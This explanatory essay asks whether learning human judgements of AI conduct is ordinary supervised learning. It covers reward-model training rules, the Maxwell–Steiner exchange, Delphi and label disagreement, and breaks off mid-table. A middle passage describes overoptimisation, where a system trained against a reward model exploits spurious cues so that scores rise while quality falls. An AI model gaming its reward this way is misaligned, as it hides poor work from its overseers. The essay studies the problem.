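# Is learning human judgements of AI behaviour a different problem from ordinary supervised learning?

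## The claim and where it comes from

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a model to examples that people have labelled with answers. Labellers might mark photographs "cat" or "no cat", and the model learns a rule that connects the photographs to the labels. Developers then apply the rule to photographs that nobody has labelled. They now do something very similar with the behaviour of AI systems. People mark what a system did as "desired" or "undesired", or say which of two replies is better, and a model learns to predict these judgements.

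Researchers disagree about whether learning human judgements of AI behaviour is a new kind of problem. On the same-problem view, it is ordinary supervised learning with different labels. On the different-problem view, it needs methods of its own. The answer affects where researchers should direct their effort. If the same-problem view is right, anyone who improves a general learning algorithm also helps to make AI systems behave well, perhaps without meaning to. If it is wrong, that work could succeed completely without reducing the main difficulty.

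### From cats to conduct

Suppose a person labels a thousand photographs, half of which contain a cat. The computer reads each photograph as a long list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns this list into a probability that the person wrote "cat". The training rule then calculates a penalty, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label the person wrote. If the label is "cat", a probability of 0.9 for "cat" gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.61. Many thousands of times, the computer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty.

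A model could score perfectly on those thousand photographs by memorising them, so developers test it on others they held back. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the set-up abstractly. A function f relates a space of inputs X to a space of outputs Y, the training set is a set of (x, y) pairs, and the measure of success is the expected loss at points outside that set.

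The same program can be trained on different data. Each input is now a record of something an AI system did, such as the log of an assistant that somebody asked to free up space on a laptop. The labeller writes "desired" on a log in which the assistant empties a cache and "undesired" on one in which it deletes the family photographs. Text can be turned into numbers about as easily as pixels can, and neither the penalty nor the weight updates refer to cats, so both can stay the same. The same-problem view has considerable intuitive appeal, and most of it comes from this substitution.

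### Why the examples never settle the new cases

Both versions of the exercise face an old difficulty. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that give different answers for every input outside the set. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of this argument that needs only counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and training reveals the right answer for $m$ of the inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules then agree with all of the training data. For any input outside the training set, $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules give each possible answer, so the data alone don't favour any answer.

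Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and answers. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Nearly everybody would guess 0, from the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But the rule

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where every result means its remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations just as well, because the product vanishes at each of them. It sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three points in total. One might protest that $f_2$ is contrived, a member of a big family of cubic formulas that could match any three points at all. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that $f_2$ also belongs to a family of just 361 rules, exactly as many as there are straight-line rules of the kind that includes $f_1$. Whatever makes $f_1$ the better guess, it isn't in the data.

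That extra ingredient is called inductive bias. It is whatever in a model and its training makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) takes the valid lesson of these theorems to be that every procedure working from data alone must have such a bias. A learner without a bias can't acquire one from past experience either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a learner that has seen the full solutions to many earlier problems and must guess the solution to the next.

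The laptop logs illustrate this for conduct. "Undesired if the assistant deletes photographs" and "undesired if it destroys something that the owner cannot get back" could both fit the same thousand logs. If the assistant then deleted a tax return that the owner could not recover, only the second rule would classify that as undesired.

The same counting applies to recognising cats, so none of this by itself supports the different-problem view. People cite no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to build a specially tailored method for each problem, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they shouldn't. The theorems average over all possible labellings, nearly all of which are patternless, while real data sets have enough structure to compress well. In one experiment, they reshaped tables of data, on subjects such as clicks and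 airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision, which still generalised, with provable bounds. GPT-3, a large language model, gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights. If one learner biased towards simple rules can handle such different material, perhaps it can learn verdicts on behaviour too.

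That is real support for the same-problem view, but it is incomplete, because Goldblum and colleagues ask whether a learner suits a given problem and treat how a trained model fares on cases unlike its training cases as a separate question. Ian Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a summary of his lecture on defending machine-learning models against inputs designed to fool them, notes that most work in the field has traditionally assumed "independent and identically distributed" examples. This means that the training cases and the later ones all come from one source. The assumption fails under distribution shift, when the cases a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. This happens to a cat classifier trained on daylight photographs when somebody installs it in a night camera. It would also happen to a model trained on laptop logs if it were used on a hospital's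 records server, where an equally simple rule may go wrong with worse consequences.

### The exchange between Maxwell and Steiner

A 2019 exchange between John Maxwell and Charlie Steiner states both views compactly. It took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI safety. Steiner had posted about value learning, the project of getting machines to learn what people value. He partly favoured general-purpose methods. He complained that a current proposal relied on too many hand-designed parts, and recalled how big models had overtaken hand-designed features in image recognition. But he doubted that a model trained purely to predict people would sort the world into the same categories as people do. If it didn't, he expected it to extend their values to new cases in ways people would not.

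Maxwell replied that these worries were all about generalisation, which everyone in machine learning already regards as central. He argued that if current algorithms generalise too poorly, somebody has to fix that before human-level AI can exist, so the fix will be available by the time anyone needs it for safety. He did not think labels from humans changed the nature of the problem, since such labels are common.

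Steiner answered that generalisation does not come from the algorithm alone. His example was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout helps image classifiers because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and people know that image categories mostly have smooth boundaries. For human values, he argued, somebody has to do the hard work of supplying the corresponding knowledge. Maxwell thought this knowledge could come from training on other tasks. He then relayed Goodfellow's remark that machine-learning researchers have been working on alignment for decades, because object recognition already means learning human preferences about images.

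In a workshop talk at the NIPS machine-learning conference, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, Goodfellow (2017) asked his audience to consider alignment as "learning and respecting human preferences". On this view, object recognition is learning "human preferences about how to categorize images", and sentiment analysis (sorting sentences by their tone) is learning human preferences about how to categorize sentences.

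Maxwell quoted Goodfellow's context slide but left out his main claim, which was that anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first (stopping models from failing on inputs chosen to fool them). Goodfellow gave the example of searching for the input that a classifier scores highest as "airplane", and described this as maximising the model's estimate of a human preference. Classifiers often assign much higher confidence to inputs built to fool them than to natural inputs they classify correctly. He argued that maximising a learned reward puts the underlying model in the same position as a model under attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, gives the same account of the talk, saying that an advanced agent could stumble into such inputs for its own reward function without any attacker. So Goodfellow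 did treat images and conduct as one problem, but he thought it was unsolved for images.

Steiner's objection to the remark was different. He thought object recognition could just as well be described as learning human *behaviour* at sorting images, and he would count an AI as a failure if it did exactly what a person would do, or what a labeller would mark as correct. He doubted that people can reliably tell a machine what they value by typing at it, and he thought that even a perfect imitation of human moral answers would fall short of what the future may require. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann et al., 2025) has since made a related argument on statistical grounds, that aligning a system only with human intentions may be too strong a restriction even when the aim is to fulfil them.

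He then separated three things that "generalise well" could mean for a model with a large training set of people's answers to moral questions:

- Same-distribution generalisation is predicting the answers to further questions from the same source. Steiner thought that most work on images and sentences was of this kind.
- New-situation generalisation is predicting what people would answer about kinds of case absent from training, much as a model that has seen the numbers up to 20 in binary might have to produce 33.
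- Better-than-label generalisation is giving the answer people meant or would want, where it differs from the one they would give. Steiner's comparison was an agent that learns Atari games from human demonstrations and ends up playing better than any human. Such agents often rely on a model of the human expert, which at the time researchers mostly wrote by hand.

Progress on the mathematically simple task of same-distribution generalisation, he said, need not carry the other two along with it.

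Later work on reward models (models trained on human labels to score behaviour as the labellers would) supports at least the separation. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one domain, tests them on held-out cases from that domain and on other domains, and treats the two tests as measuring different things. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and replies, but 65.69% after some words in the replies were replaced with random ones. If accuracy there means picking the better of two replies, as it usually does, guessing would get 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. An image classifier can also lose accuracy when somebody scrambles part of the picture, so the result doesn't show that conduct is special.

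Maxwell accepted the distinction and said that his interest was in new-situation generalisation. Strange moral cases, where people's intuitions scatter, looked to him like distribution shift under another name. He thought that one could get from there to better-than-label answers by having the system put ambiguous cases to people. His argument, in order, comes to this:

1. Labels from people are normal in machine learning.
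2. The same algorithms and tricks work whether or not the labels express human values, and nobody in the field divides it along that line.
3. So far nobody has needed special methods for generalising about human preferences in particular.
4. Therefore learning human preferences is not, fundamentally, a different problem.

He invited correction on the third premise. He also said that his remarks applied only to supervised learning, not to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

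Steiner replied that he would call methods special if they contain an explicit model of the human. He named inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, and parts of imitation learning. He wasn't sure this addressed Maxwell's point, since Maxwell might have meant lower-level changes, such as a different way of updating the weights. He added that people are also subject to distribution shift. When asked about situations far from their experience, they may protect their self-image or answer overconfidently. An AI system should therefore model the people who answer rather than simply trust them.

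### How far the argument goes

Maxwell's first premise is true, and few would contest it. The second has some support beyond the work of Goldblum and colleagues. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented an algorithm, developed with DeepMind's safety team, that infers what people want from being told which of two behaviours is better. In his talk, Goodfellow counted such work among efforts to make reinforcement learning more like supervised learning. He agreed that these efforts made reinforcement learning work, and asked whether they made it robust.

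*And all the shoggoths merely players*, a later LessWrong piece, takes the second premise further. It argues that deep learning has already hit very precise targets, such as fluent English and photorealistic images, and that if those were engineering problems, it is hard to see what theoretical barrier would keep moral decision-making from being one too. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims the problem can't be solved, but a weaker reason to predict that it will be, because people can see whether a picture came out well but can't always tell whether a decision was good.

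The argument depends most on its third premise, which had little evidence behind it in 2019. The 2017 work on human preferences used simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to the goal, such as a backflip. The labeller could see everything that mattered. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still presented the approach as a research direction that rested on two assumptions and aimed for a "minimal viable product". Hardly anyone had yet trained a system on judgements of behaviour that was long, unfamiliar or hard to assess, which is where proponents of the different-problem view expect trouble.

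The fact that nobody had seen a need for a special method by 2019 is weak evidence for the same-problem view if few people had tried the hard cases, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there was a 10% chance that anyone had made a serious attempt at those cases by then, and that, if the different-problem view is true, such an attempt would reveal the need 80% of the time. The chance of having seen no such need is then $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.92$ under the different-problem view and 1 under the same-problem view. The observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the same-problem view by $1/0.92$, or roughly 1.09, which barely changes them. If the chance of an attempt were 90% instead, the factor would be about 3.6. So the observation can become good evidence, but only as people try the hard cases.

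Steiner's counterexamples have a similar weakness. Maxwell claimed that nobody had needed special methods or found them particularly useful. Inverse reinforcement learning shows only that such methods exist. A researcher can build an explicit model of a human into a system that would have done just as well without one.

### What would count as a special method

The word "special" needs a stricter definition. A method is special if it is needed because the labels are human judgements of behaviour, and if other classification problems with equally noisy labels, equal distribution shift and equal optimisation pressure would not need it. If a technique fixes a model of human judgements, but an image classifier with the same problems would have needed it too, the technique belongs to machine learning in general, regardless of who invented it or why.

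It also matters which part of the process changes. A developer can change the training rule, meaning the penalty and the way the computer adjusts the weights. The developer can also keep that rule and change the labels, for instance by asking "which of these two is better?" instead of "is this desired?". Comparisons suit judgements of conduct, but they would also suit judgements of how attractive photographs are, so they fail the test. Finally, the developer can change how the model is used after training. It might score finished work once a day, or another system might be trained to get high scores from it.

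Changes of this last kind cause most of the confusion, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains why. Developers collect people's comparisons on one range of replies, but a system trained against the reward model then produces a different range. The reward model may have learned that length predicts preference, which does little harm while it only scores ordinary replies. Once another system is trained to score highly, training pushes it to exploit that correlation. Scores then rise while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

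The matched-case test shows that this is not specific to behaviour, because Goodfellow's search for the perfect "airplane" puts an image classifier under the same pressure. But few people use image classifiers that way, whereas one of the main reasons to build a reward model is to train an AI system against it. Maxwell leaves that use out by restricting his argument to supervised learning. Even if he is right about the learning problem as he defined it, a developer who wants a well-behaved system would still have work to do that his argument doesn't cover.

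Explicit models of the human are a better candidate. They are supposed to help when labellers make systematic errors, so that the answers they give differ from the answers they meant. The fair comparison is with an image data set whose labellers err just as systematically, for example by labelling every small dog in poor light a cat. If a model of the labeller is equally necessary there, Steiner's best example is a general method for handling bad labels. If it is necessary for learning human judgements but not for classifying images, that result is the correction Maxwell asked for.

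## Training a model on human judgements of behaviour

The training rule is the easiest part of the process to inspect because it is a formula. If judgements of behaviour needed special treatment here, the formula would differ from the one used to train a cat classifier.

Learning from single verdicts is ordinary supervised learning, specifically binary classification. Suppose labellers mark each laptop log "desired" or "undesired". The model takes a log as input and outputs a score $s$, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the score into a probability that the labeller marked the log "desired". A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. The penalty, or loss, is the same as in the cat example.

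### From a choice to a score

Language model developers mostly ask people for comparisons instead. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert explains that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He adds that almost everyone trains on pairs and reduces finer ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

The process starts with a prompt, such as a request to free up space on a laptop. A language model writes two replies, and a person picks the better one. The reward model then reads the prompt with the first reply and produces a score $r_1$, and reads the prompt with the second reply and produces $r_2$. It scores each reply without seeing the other. The Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

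$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard way to build a reward model.

Suppose the scores are $r_1 = 1.2$ and $r_2 = 0.4$. The difference is 0.8, so $P$ is about 0.69. If the person preferred the first reply, the loss is about 0.37. If the person preferred the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the chosen reply's score and lower the other's. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave the wrong answer, which is 0.31 when the person prefers the first reply. The gradient for a cat classifier's score has the same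 form.

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each measured feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid. If a reward model also computes its scores as weighted sums, then the score difference $r_1 - r_2$ is a weighted sum of the differences between the two replies' features, and training the model is logistic regression on those differences. Modern reward models compute the score with a neural network, as modern image classifiers do, and *From Approximation to Emergence* still describes their training as logistic regression on reward differences.

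Since only the difference between scores counts, adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes no prediction. The scores therefore rank the replies to a prompt, but no point on the scale marks where acceptable conduct begins. If both replies would delete the family photographs, the labeller still has to pick one, and the model learns only which is less bad. Single verdicts do provide such a point, because a score of 0 means that "desired" and "undesired" are equally likely. The label format therefore matters, but this is also true for judgements of things other than conduct.

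The rule also makes assumptions about people, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out. It assumes that each reply has one true, fixed value, that each labeller judges that value with a personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-like curve. If the differences follow the normal distribution instead, the result is a rule that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Lambert objects more broadly that preferences drift, depend on how someone frames the question, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each reply a single score cannot reproduce circular preferences.

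### Is the comparison rule needed?

The Bradley–Terry rule was originally used for problems closer to ranking sports teams. Sun and colleagues point to a modern version, a public arena in which 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot on average. With that much data, a statistician can simply estimate one score per chatbot. A reward model has much less data on each reply, because each reply usually appears in a single comparison. $N$ replies then give only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The rule still works here only because the reward model is a supervised learner that computes each score from the text, so comparisons between other replies help it score this one.

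Sun and colleagues then asked whether developers need the tournament rule. To pick the best of several replies, a reward model only has to put them in the right order. So they tried a cruder method, in which they broke up the pairs, marked every chosen reply as a positive example and every rejected reply as a negative one, and trained ordinary classifiers on these examples. They used the classifier's score before the sigmoid as the reward. One classifier was a small neural network and the other was LightGBM, an off-the-shelf program that builds decision trees. Both worked from numerical summaries of the text produced by six language models. The team tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 500 replies to a prompt.

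Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% towards 38%.

The labels in these experiments came from existing reward models, which the team treated as the truth, rather than from people. The simulated mistakes fell mostly on close calls, so the experiments did not test what happens if people err in a consistent direction. Still, the result counts against the view that comparisons of conduct need their own learning rule, since software that wasn't designed for preferences, or even for pairs, performed about as well as such a rule or better.

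### When order is not enough

Ranking outcomes correctly is enough for choosing among finished replies, but choosing under uncertainty also requires knowing how much better or worse each outcome is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the good outcome scores 2, the mediocre one scores 1, and the risky action ends in catastrophe one time in ten. If the catastrophe scores −3, the risky action averages 1.5 and is the better choice. If it scores −30, the order of the three outcomes is unchanged, but the risky action averages −1.2 and the safe action is better.

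A choice between two replies shows which one someone prefers, but not how strongly. To capture strength, ResponseRank sorts a group of comparisons by a sign of it, such as how many labellers agreed, and trains the model so that the gaps between the two replies' scores fall in the same order. The ranking also includes a fixed entry with a gap of 0 in last place, so training also pushes each gap to favour the reply that the labeller chose.

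Suppose a model picks the right winner in two comparisons, one that labellers agreed on and one that split them, with a score gap of 1.7 in one and 0.5 in the other. The total Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.64 whichever comparison has the larger gap. ResponseRank's loss is about 0.87 if the larger gap is in the comparison that labellers agreed on, and about 1.76 if it is in the other. ResponseRank therefore trains the model to predict the strength of preferences as well as the winners.

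Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on a set of text comparisons that four people each had judged. When they used agreement among the four as the sign of strength, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with Bradley–Terry. The method also matched the final Bradley–Terry result on that test with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking labellers instead whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and using the time they took to answer did not help. The labelling form asked for written justifications, so slow answers may have reflected typing more than hesitation.

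The gain seems to come more from the extra information in the labels than from anything specific to behaviour. If three out of four people label a blurry photograph "cat", the disagreement is informative in the same way. The rule that ResponseRank uses to score rankings is also decades old, and when a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry.

### Training the system itself

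A developer can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model itself on the same pairs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so DPO can define a reply's score as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the system now gives to reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability it gave before this training began, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. These scores go into the Bradley–Terry rule in place of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the loss is again $-\log P$.

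Suppose training has tripled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the difference in scores is $\log 3 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 6$, so $P$ is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the loss is about 0.15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same changes give a $P$ of only about 0.54, so training keeps raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to that of the rejected one.

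Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar method to single verdicts, such as a thumbs up or down. It takes the same kind of score, subtracts a reference point that tracks how far the system as a whole has moved from its starting version, and applies the sigmoid. Training pushes the result up for desired replies and down for undesired ones. KTO is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people weigh losses and gains differently. A developer can likewise give the two kinds of verdict different weights.

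KTO comes closer than the other rules here to what Steiner had in mind, because the shape of its penalty is based partly on a theory of how humans choose. But part of that shape's effect is quite general. KTO's penalty levels off when the system is badly wrong about an example, whereas the logarithmic penalty corrects the system most strongly there. Levelling off is useful if the example is mislabelled, and it would be just as useful for mislabelled photographs.

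The resemblance to classification is limited because a language model has to produce replies, whereas a classifier only has to sort the cases it is given. In the DPO example, if training instead cut the chosen reply to half its old probability and the rejected reply to a twelfth, the ratio between the two changes would still be 6, so the loss would be identical. But the model would be less likely to give the good reply, and the missing probability would have gone to replies that nobody compared.

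This gap between sorting and producing helps make sense of *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), which argues that preference learning has yet to reach "the conceptual maturity of classification". Win rate is how often people would prefer a system's reply to a competitor's. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only a form of win rate respects both what people prefer and how often each reply occurs in the data. Methods that aim directly at win rate have two theoretical advantages that DPO lacks. In practice, these methods often did worse because they are harder to optimise. How well the optimisation went predicted the results better than the choice of objective did.

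Zhang and Ranganath's complaint is serious evidence against treating the field as finished. It supports the view that learning human judgements is a different problem less than it might seem to, because they are writing about systems that generate replies. Even if they are right, training a reward model could still be ordinary classification. Their complaint would apply equally to a program that generates pictures and learns from people's choices between them.

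### Delphi

The evidence so far has been about formulas and simulated labels. Delphi, introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), is a direct test of what ordinary training can do with judgements of everyday conduct. It takes a short description of an action and predicts people's verdict on it. For example, it outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

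The team started with UNICORN, an 11-billion-weight language model specialised in common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million judgements, which they had gathered from four existing collections and put into one format. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical reply, takes the training objective to be the log-probability of the labellers' written judgements, or something close to it. This is the same penalty used for the cat classifier, except that the label is a phrase such as "it's rude" instead of "cat".

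Delphi matched the labellers on 92.8% of the judgements held back from the same collection. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two general language models not trained on the collection. They conclude that developers need to teach moral judgement explicitly. Some of the gap probably reflects unfamiliarity with the labels, since GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included a few worked examples.

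Even with only 0.1% of the training examples, or at most 1,700 judgements, the model reached 86.9%. So few examples could hardly have taught it what libraries, bears and driving licences are. Most of the knowledge it needed must have come from its earlier training on other material, as Maxwell had expected.

The high score measures only generalisation to data from the same distribution, and the failures appeared when the public got access to Delphi. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website added a disclaimer within days. In an example from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, Delphi rated becoming a robot as "bad" but becoming a cyborg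 as "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues report pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Their labellers were mostly educated, white and American.

Most of these cases look like the failures of any classifier given unusual inputs, particularly when thousands of people are looking for embarrassing mistakes. Few labellers would have judged a present worth $15 million. The cause of one failure is less clear. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts, along with their view that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An accuracy score can't show whether Delphi generalised badly from labellers who would have agreed with the team, or correctly learned the judgements of labellers who would have excused the driver.

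### How accurate reward models are now

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful public test for this question. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased requests from real users. In most areas, a reward model must score one right reply above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best of the more than 100 models tested averaged 84.1%.

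That model scored 96.7% on safety, which tests whether an assistant rightly complied with or refused a request that touches on harm, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". If judgements of conduct were especially hard to learn, one might have expected the reverse. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how well the model judges safety. Malik and colleagues were deliberately conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, so the prompts that remained have fairly settled answers.

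Models score much higher on an older test, the first RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0% on it for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-weight model that scored 76.5% on RewardBench 2. A smaller model from the Skywork series scored 93.1% on the old test and 73.1% on the new one. Part of the drop is due to the format, because the old test offered only one wrong reply and the new one offers three. A model that beat each of three wrong replies 93.1% of the time, independently, would beat all three about 81% of the time. The format therefore accounts for at most 12 of the 20 points, so the new material must also be harder.

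Results from 2026 show no dramatic change. However, public tables may miss the best models because, as Lambert notes, industrial practice is closed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6% on the first RewardBench for its new method, half a point above the small Skywork model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports RewardBench 2 scores for about twenty models, most of them older. The highest score was 78.2%, for a model that had scored 78.4% in the table by Malik and colleagues.

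### Has this step needed a new rule?

Wang and colleagues' own method is the most ambitious departure among these. It predicts a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score, so it can represent a reply that some people love and others hate. It generates these scores by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, as many image generators do. Averaged over several benchmarks, it scored 66.2%, compared with 62.3% for a conventional model trained on the same data. On RewardBench 2 alone, it scored slightly lower than the conventional model, 65.6% compared with 66.5%. When the training data consist of pairs, its loss still includes a Bradley–Terry term.

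Lambert calls inverse reinforcement learning, Steiner's main example of a special method, conceptually close to this work but "oddly absent" from practice. Its absence shows that developers can get usable scores without inferring people's goals from their actions, though doing so might still help. A fair test would have to compare both approaches on the same labels.

On the present evidence, though, the training rule supports Maxwell's view. Developers have trained useful reward models with a formula from 1952, an ordinary classifier can often replace it, and the refinements that help would also work for comparisons of photographs. But none of these rules can check whether a label is correct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that even if Delphi predicts held-out judgements well, nobody should expect it to do more than mimic the population that supplied them. A perfectly trained cat classifier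 has the same limitation, but it matters less there because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat.

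## Disagreement and norms in the labels

People disagree about what photographs show more than one might expect, though they may rarely disagree about cats. The usual reference point is ImageNet, a collection that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers have compared vision models on its 50,000 validation images for over a decade. If its labels were clean while labels on conduct were contested, the two learning problems might differ in kind.

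### How clean image labels are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for mistakes in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five people then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet about 6% were, or 2,916 images.

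Many of these wrong labels had no clear replacement. For 1,428 of the 2,916 images, most checkers accepted the program's alternative label. For the rest, they saw both objects, saw neither, or could not agree. Among film reviews labelled positive or negative, they accepted the alternative for only 173 of 725 wrong labels. Judging the tone of a review seems to have a clear answer less often than naming an object does, yet both are standard supervised learning tasks.

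Some of ImageNet's categories are arbitrary. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that the dataset separates "sunglass" from "sunglasses" and "laptop" from "notebook". ImageNet also allows only one label per photograph, although a picture of a desk may show a computer, a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked at random among the correct labels for the "desktop computer" photographs would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to produce.

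Beyer and colleagues relabelled the images by asking five people about each proposed label. They combined the answers using Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates how error-prone each person is, and this worked better than a majority vote. Estimating each person's errors is a modest version of what Steiner called a special method, an explicit model of the human, and it was useful for naming objects in photographs.

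*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough relabelling of ImageNet. It estimates that about 12% of the labels are wrong and finds that a third of the photographs need more than one label. The seven annotators had to keep changing their rules. At first they labelled every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited themselves to objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face.

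The team settled some of the disputes with evidence. They learned that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. They could not have settled other disputes this way, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

### Agreement about conduct

People usually agree less when they judge conduct. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) collects figures from earlier studies of online moderation. Expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.46. In a study of 24,000 tweets, the labelling company reported 92% agreement, but a majority of labellers marked only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, and all of them did so for only 1.3%. The high overall figure came from the many tweets that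 hardly anyone found hateful. In another study, giving people a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

Outsiders can rarely check the equivalent figures for the comparisons used to train AI assistants. Lambert notes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. He lists whether disagreement in such data is noise or signal as an open question.

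The answer depends partly on whether people stick to their opinions. Someone who calls a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday may just have been careless. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to separate slips from settled opinions, meaning the answer each person would give most often if asked repeatedly. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, two answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability

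$$r = 2p(1-p).$$

So we can work out $p$ from how often people contradict themselves. In one group of closely contested comments from a large data set on toxicity, $r$ was 0.291, which makes $p$ about 0.18. Suppose six of ten labellers call such a comment toxic. Correcting for slips gives an estimate that about 65% of people's settled opinions are "toxic" and 35% "not toxic", so nearly all of the disagreement remains.

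The team then took an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer. The usual way of scoring compares each prediction with the majority label, so this classifier is perfect by definition. They scored it against the settled opinions of individual labellers instead:

| Task | Measure | Usual score | Score counting stable disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.73 |
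| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% |
| Which meaning of a word is intended | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

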